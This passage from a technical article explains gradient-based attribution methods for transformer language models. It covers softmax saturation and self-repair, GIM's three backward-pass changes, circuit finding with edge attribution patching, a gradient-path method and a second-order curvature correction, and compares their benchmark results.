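∂sj/∂aj = sj(1 − sj), and ∂sk/∂aj = −sj · sk for every other word k.

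Multiplying each of these slopes by the matching gk and adding them up gives

∂z/∂aj = sj · (gj − Σ gk sk) = sj · Σ sk (gj − gk).

In the last sum, a word with a tiny weight contributes almost nothing, and a word with the same g as word j contributes nothing. The gradient therefore vanishes if all the words that receive substantial attention have the same g.

Suppose the scores are 4, 4 and 0, the values are 1, 1 and 0, and z is the head's output, so each gk is the value of word k. The weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. Only the third word contributes to the sum for the first score, so the gradient with respect to that score is 0.495 · 0.009 · (1 − 0) = 0.0045. Setting the first score to 0 lowers the output only to 0.982, but setting both high scores to 0 lowers it to 0.667. The head behaves much like Network A, where either input can replace the other.

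The softmax can also saturate without any redundancy. With scores of 8, 0 and 0 and values of 1, 0 and 0, the output's gradient with respect to the first score is only 0.0007, yet setting that score to 0 lowers the output from 0.999 to 0.333. Removing the score therefore shows its importance even though the gradient doesn't, whereas in self-repair neither method shows it.

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They considered only sets of attention weights that included one of the 1% most important weights. They counted a case if at least two words had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal g values (a standard deviation below 10% of the mean). Every input contained such cases, between 65 and 1,200 on average, depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately.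 That gap largely results from how they selected the cases, so the counts are more informative. The counts are still hard to judge, because every head in every layer computes a set of weights for each word, which makes many thousands of sets for a text of a few hundred words.

### The three changes to the backward pass

Under its new rule, GIM runs the model at the normal softmax temperature of 1, then recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2 for the backward pass. A softmax with temperature T divides all scores by T before it computes the weights, so a higher temperature makes the weights more even. In the example, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the first score's gradient rises from 0.0045 to 0.468 · 0.063 = 0.030. The gradient rises because the third word, which has a different value, now gets more weight. If all the words had the same value, the gradient would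 correctly be zero at any temperature, since the scores could not affect the output.

The exact derivative of a softmax at temperature T contains an additional factor of 1/T, which would halve the result to 0.015. GIM omits this factor. Including it would halve the credit that reaches queries and keys without changing the credit that reaches values. PyHealth, a Python library for medical data with its own version of GIM, documents that the omission matches the researchers' reference code.

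The second change is to treat the statistics in normalization layers as constants, as CP-LRP and AttnLRP do. Edin and colleagues justify this as a correction for another form of self-repair, in which normalization scales up whatever remains after a component is removed. Suppose two components each add 1 to the first entry of the vector (2, 1), and a layer divides the vector by its length. The first entry becomes 0.89. Without one of the components, the vector is (1, 1) and the entry becomes 0.71, so halving the entry before normalization lowers it by only 21% afterward. The ordinary gradient attributes 0.09 to each component, while holding the length constant attributes 0.45 to each, half of the output.

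The third change, also shared with AttnLRP, halves the gradient wherever two signals are multiplied, which happens between attention weights and values, between queries and keys, and in gated products. The gradient for a query or key passes through two products and is divided by 4, while the gradient for a value passes through one and is divided by 2. Accordingly, the defaults on the PyPI page for *gim explain*, the researchers' software package, are 0.25 for queries and keys and 0.5 for values. The page lists no setting for gated products.

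GIM is therefore close to AttnLRP. In the earlier two-word example, where the output is 3, both methods attribute 1.5 to the values. AttnLRP attributes 0.41 to the queries and keys, and GIM attributes 0.51 because of its higher temperature, so neither total reaches 3. The other main difference is that AttnLRP passes relevance through activation functions unchanged, whereas GIM uses their ordinary slope.

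A backward pass with these rules takes little more computation than a normal one, but it works only if the software finds the right layers. PyHealth describes GIM as suitable for StageNet, a recurrent model with a softmax but no standard attention layers. However, PyHealth's code replaces only attention and normalization modules, so a softmax elsewhere keeps its ordinary gradient. The code also returns the modified gradient alone, whereas Edin and colleagues multiply it by the difference between the input and a reference input.

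### Finding circuits

Edin and colleagues mainly tested GIM on finding circuits, using edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to the connections (edges) between components. It estimates the importance of the edge from u to v as

(au − a′u) · ∂z/∂hv,

where au and a′u are the outputs of u on the original input and on an altered one, and hv is the input of v. A single backward pass covers all edges, of which even the small GPT-2 model has 32,491. GIM changes only how the backward pass computes ∂z/∂hv.

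The researchers used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits of ten sizes from the highest-scoring edges and feeds activations from the altered input into all other edges. It measures how strongly each circuit's output favors the right answer over a wrong one, on a scale where 0 is the performance of an empty circuit and 1 is that of the full model. The score is the area under the curve of this measure across circuit sizes. It can exceed 1 because a circuit without the components that favor the wrong answer can outperform the full model.

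Averaged over 11 combinations of model and task, GIM scored 2.13, the best integrated-gradients variant with benchmark results for all tasks scored 1.56, and plain edge attribution patching scored 0.93. GIM beat the integrated-gradients variant in all 11 combinations. Edin and colleagues describe the gains as especially large for arithmetic and science questions, but on arithmetic GIM scored 1.09 and the integrated-gradients variant 0.99. The largest relative gain was for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions about colors, where GIM scored 2.47 and the variant 1.16.

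GIM does not stand out on the benchmark's other measure, which selects edges by the absolute size of their scores and measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's. GIM and integrated gradients both averaged 0.07 and plain edge attribution patching averaged 0.08, where lower is better. Edin and colleagues consider this measure flawed because it penalizes a method for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. They suggest that GIM's strength is distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones. That interpretation is reasonable, but GIM still has no demonstrated advantage for finding a small circuit that imitates the whole model, including its mistakes.

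In separate layer-by-layer tests of three models, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients had a slight advantage in the middle and late layers.

### Scoring input words

The second set of tests scored the input words on six datasets, including fact checking, film reviews and hate speech. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output as words are removed one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same average when the lowest-scoring words are removed first, so lower is better. The table averages the results over the 30 combinations of dataset and model (three Llama and two Qwen models) on which AttnLRP could run.

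| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

GIM and AttnLRP performed similarly, and both were far ahead of the other methods. On comprehensiveness, GIM scored higher in 17 combinations, AttnLRP in 9, and they tied in 4. On sufficiency, GIM led in 21 and AttnLRP in 5, again with 4 ties. DeepLIFT did no better than gradient times input, even though it was designed for saturation. This may be due more to attention than to finite differences, since DeepLIFT has no settled rule for products of two signals.

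### What each change contributes

Edin and colleagues also tested GIM's three changes by removing each one from the full method and by adding each one alone to the plain gradient. The table shows average comprehensiveness over the same six datasets and five models, which here include one Gemma model and exclude the largest Llama. The plain gradient scored 0.38 and the full method 0.67.

| Change | Added alone to the plain gradient | Removed from GIM |
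|---|---|---|
| Softmax temperature | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Constant normalization | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Halved products | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The softmax rule makes almost no difference on average. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, removing the rule lowered comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.68. Removing constant normalization lowered it to 0.36, and removing the halved products lowered it to 0.45. For the smaller Qwen model, comprehensiveness was higher without the softmax rule on five of the six datasets. Removing the rule worsened average sufficiency slightly, from 0.29 to 0.32, whereas removing constant normalization worsened it to 0.56 and removing the halved products worsened it to 0.60.

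The exact temperature hardly matters either. On film reviews, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.68 at a temperature of 1, and 0.71 at both 2 and 100. At 100, the attention weights used in the backward pass are almost equal, whatever the attention scores are. Very high temperatures lowered results in some cases. For example, the smaller Qwen model fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on the same reviews.

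Edin and colleagues say that each component contributes meaningfully and that the changes help mainly in combination. The second claim holds for constant normalization and halved products. Constant normalization adds a lot when products are halved, but without halved products, constant normalization and the softmax rule together score no better than the plain gradient. The evidence for the softmax rule is weak in either combination.

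These experiments scored only input words, because circuits take much longer to test. Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over, but the softmax rule could matter more for circuits, where edges into queries and keys get their own scores. For an input word, the signal through the values may dominate. Only the same experiment on circuits would show how much of the score of 2.13, if any, depends on self-repair.

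### Joint and individual effects

Edin and colleagues raise a more basic question about the softmax rule: whether the gradient should estimate the effect of changing several scores at once. They say it depends on the causal question. If changing a component would alter several interacting scores, the gradient should estimate their joint effect, and otherwise the individual effect. GIM always assumes that several interacting scores would change, an assumption they call naive. It is hard to determine which scores a component in an early layer will affect, because the number of paths from it grows exponentially with depth.

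In the three-word example, suppose the query is 1 and the keys are 4, 4 and 0, so the scores are also 4, 4 and 0. The estimates multiply the gradient by the change. They leave out GIM's divisions, which would make both entries in the last column a quarter as large.

| Change | Actual drop in output | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key set to 0 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
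| Query set to 0 | 0.324 | 0.036 | 0.237 |

The query affects both high scores, so the higher temperature brings its estimate much closer to the truth. The first key affects only one score, and the higher temperature changes its estimate from twice too large to about 14 times too large. Recomputing the attention weights for each change, as in the correction proposed in *AtP*, would give the exact drop in both rows, but it requires a separate calculation for every query and key.

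Zhang and Wang tested how well GIM estimates individual effects. For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, its estimates were significantly worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the names task, the average error was 18% with attribution patching and 55% with GIM. GIM's rankings were also worse, so the errors were not only in scale. On factual recall with Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46% of the five most important heads and GIM found 24%.

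We should expect some loss from a method that estimates joint effects. Halving may add to it, because a component that reaches a head only through the values loses half its credit at the product, even though its real effect is no smaller. Edin and colleagues themselves call halving too coarse for single components, which may feed mostly into the query or mostly into the key. But GIM did reduce the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6% in a smaller test on Pythia-410M.

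### A path around the flat stretches

Another remedy is to keep the backward rules unchanged and take the gradient at better points. Integrated gradients takes it at points along a straight line, here from the original to the altered activation. But *EAP-GP* examined one edge in GPT-2 on the names task and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of this line.

The method in *EAP-GP* therefore chooses its own path. It starts at the original activation and compares the model's output there with the output for the altered activation. It then moves the activation in the direction that shrinks the squared difference fastest:

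next point = current point − d / |d|,

where d is the gradient of the squared difference. Dividing by the length |d| makes every step equally long, so a weak gradient still produces a full step. After five steps, the method averages the gradients it found along the way and multiplies them by the difference between the original and altered activations.

With 97.5% of GPT-2 Small's edges removed, the resulting circuit recovered 80.1% of the model's performance on a task about names, compared with 62.4% for integrated gradients and 56.9% for plain edge attribution patching. On a task about later years, where the other methods already did well, the scores were 99.8%, 97.6% and 96.3% respectively. The path takes time to build, and the method was almost five times slower than integrated gradients. The experiments covered only GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

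The formula's steps need not end at the altered activation, and its final multiplication uses the straight difference instead of the steps actually taken. As a result, the attributions are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in output. In the three-word example, with all scores at 0 as the altered activation, five steps give the two high scores a total attribution of 0.60, almost twice the actual change of 0.324. Circuit tests may not reveal this error because they mostly depend on the ranking of edges.

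The other weakness is that the path cannot start in an exactly flat region. In Network A at (1, 1), d is zero, so the rule would divide 0 by 0. The softmax never has a slope of exactly zero, so the method suits attention better than a closed ReLU.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in a component's activation, their estimate of its effect on the output M is

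∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to that activation, taken through the whole rest of the network. The full matrix would be enormous, but the formula needs only the product Hδ. Software can get this by computing the single number ∇M · δ and differentiating it once more. In practice, this takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

A single correction is accurate only for small changes. For larger ones, Zhang and Wang divide the change δ into K equal steps and apply the formula at each, so their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². For GPT-2 on names, the average error for the top five heads fell from 18% to 12% with one step and to 3% with five. For Pythia-410M on the same task, one step overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. Error remained high on factual recall, where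 five steps lowered it only from 53% to 49% for Llama-3.1-8B.

In the three-word example, one step raises the estimate for the query from 0.036 to 0.107, and five steps raise it to 0.316, close to the actual 0.324. For the first key, five steps give 0.009, which is also right. Unlike a higher temperature, the correction depends on the specified change, so it need not assume that scores always change together.

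A single step does not help in an exactly flat region, where the curvature is also zero, but several steps can if they leave the region. In Network A, five steps from (1, 1) to (0, 0) give a total attribution of 0.8, compared with an actual change in output of 1.

The size of the correction relative to the original estimate, |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|), can also help identify unreliable estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, though most of the flagged components were false alarms. For GPT-2 on names, correcting only the components flagged at a lower threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The underrated GPT-2 head that dropped from 7th to 27th place has a ratio of 1.3, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

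The warning can miss errors that do not show up in the local curvature. In the three-word example, the value is about 2 for the query but only 0.02 for the first key, even though the first key's estimate is twice as large as it should be.

Zhang and Wang also ran their correction on the circuit benchmark, which allows a comparison with GIM. The table covers the six settings that appear in both papers and uses the measure on which GIM did best. The scores come from separate experiments, but the two papers report almost the same results for plain edge attribution patching in five of the six settings.

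| Model and task | Integrated gradients | GIM | Second-order correction, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 1.63 | 2.02 | 1.76 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.16 | 2.47 | 1.33 |
| Gemma-2, names | 3.20 | 3.54 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.64 | 2.52 | 1.97 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.53 | 2.36 | 1.94 |

GIM does better in five settings and ties in the sixth, even though its estimates for individual heads are much less accurate. Isolating a circuit removes many edges at once, so joint effects may matter more, and accurate estimates for individual edges may not produce the best circuit. The second-order correction was slightly better on the benchmark's other measure, the distance from the full model's performance, averaging 0.03 compared with 0.04 for GIM.
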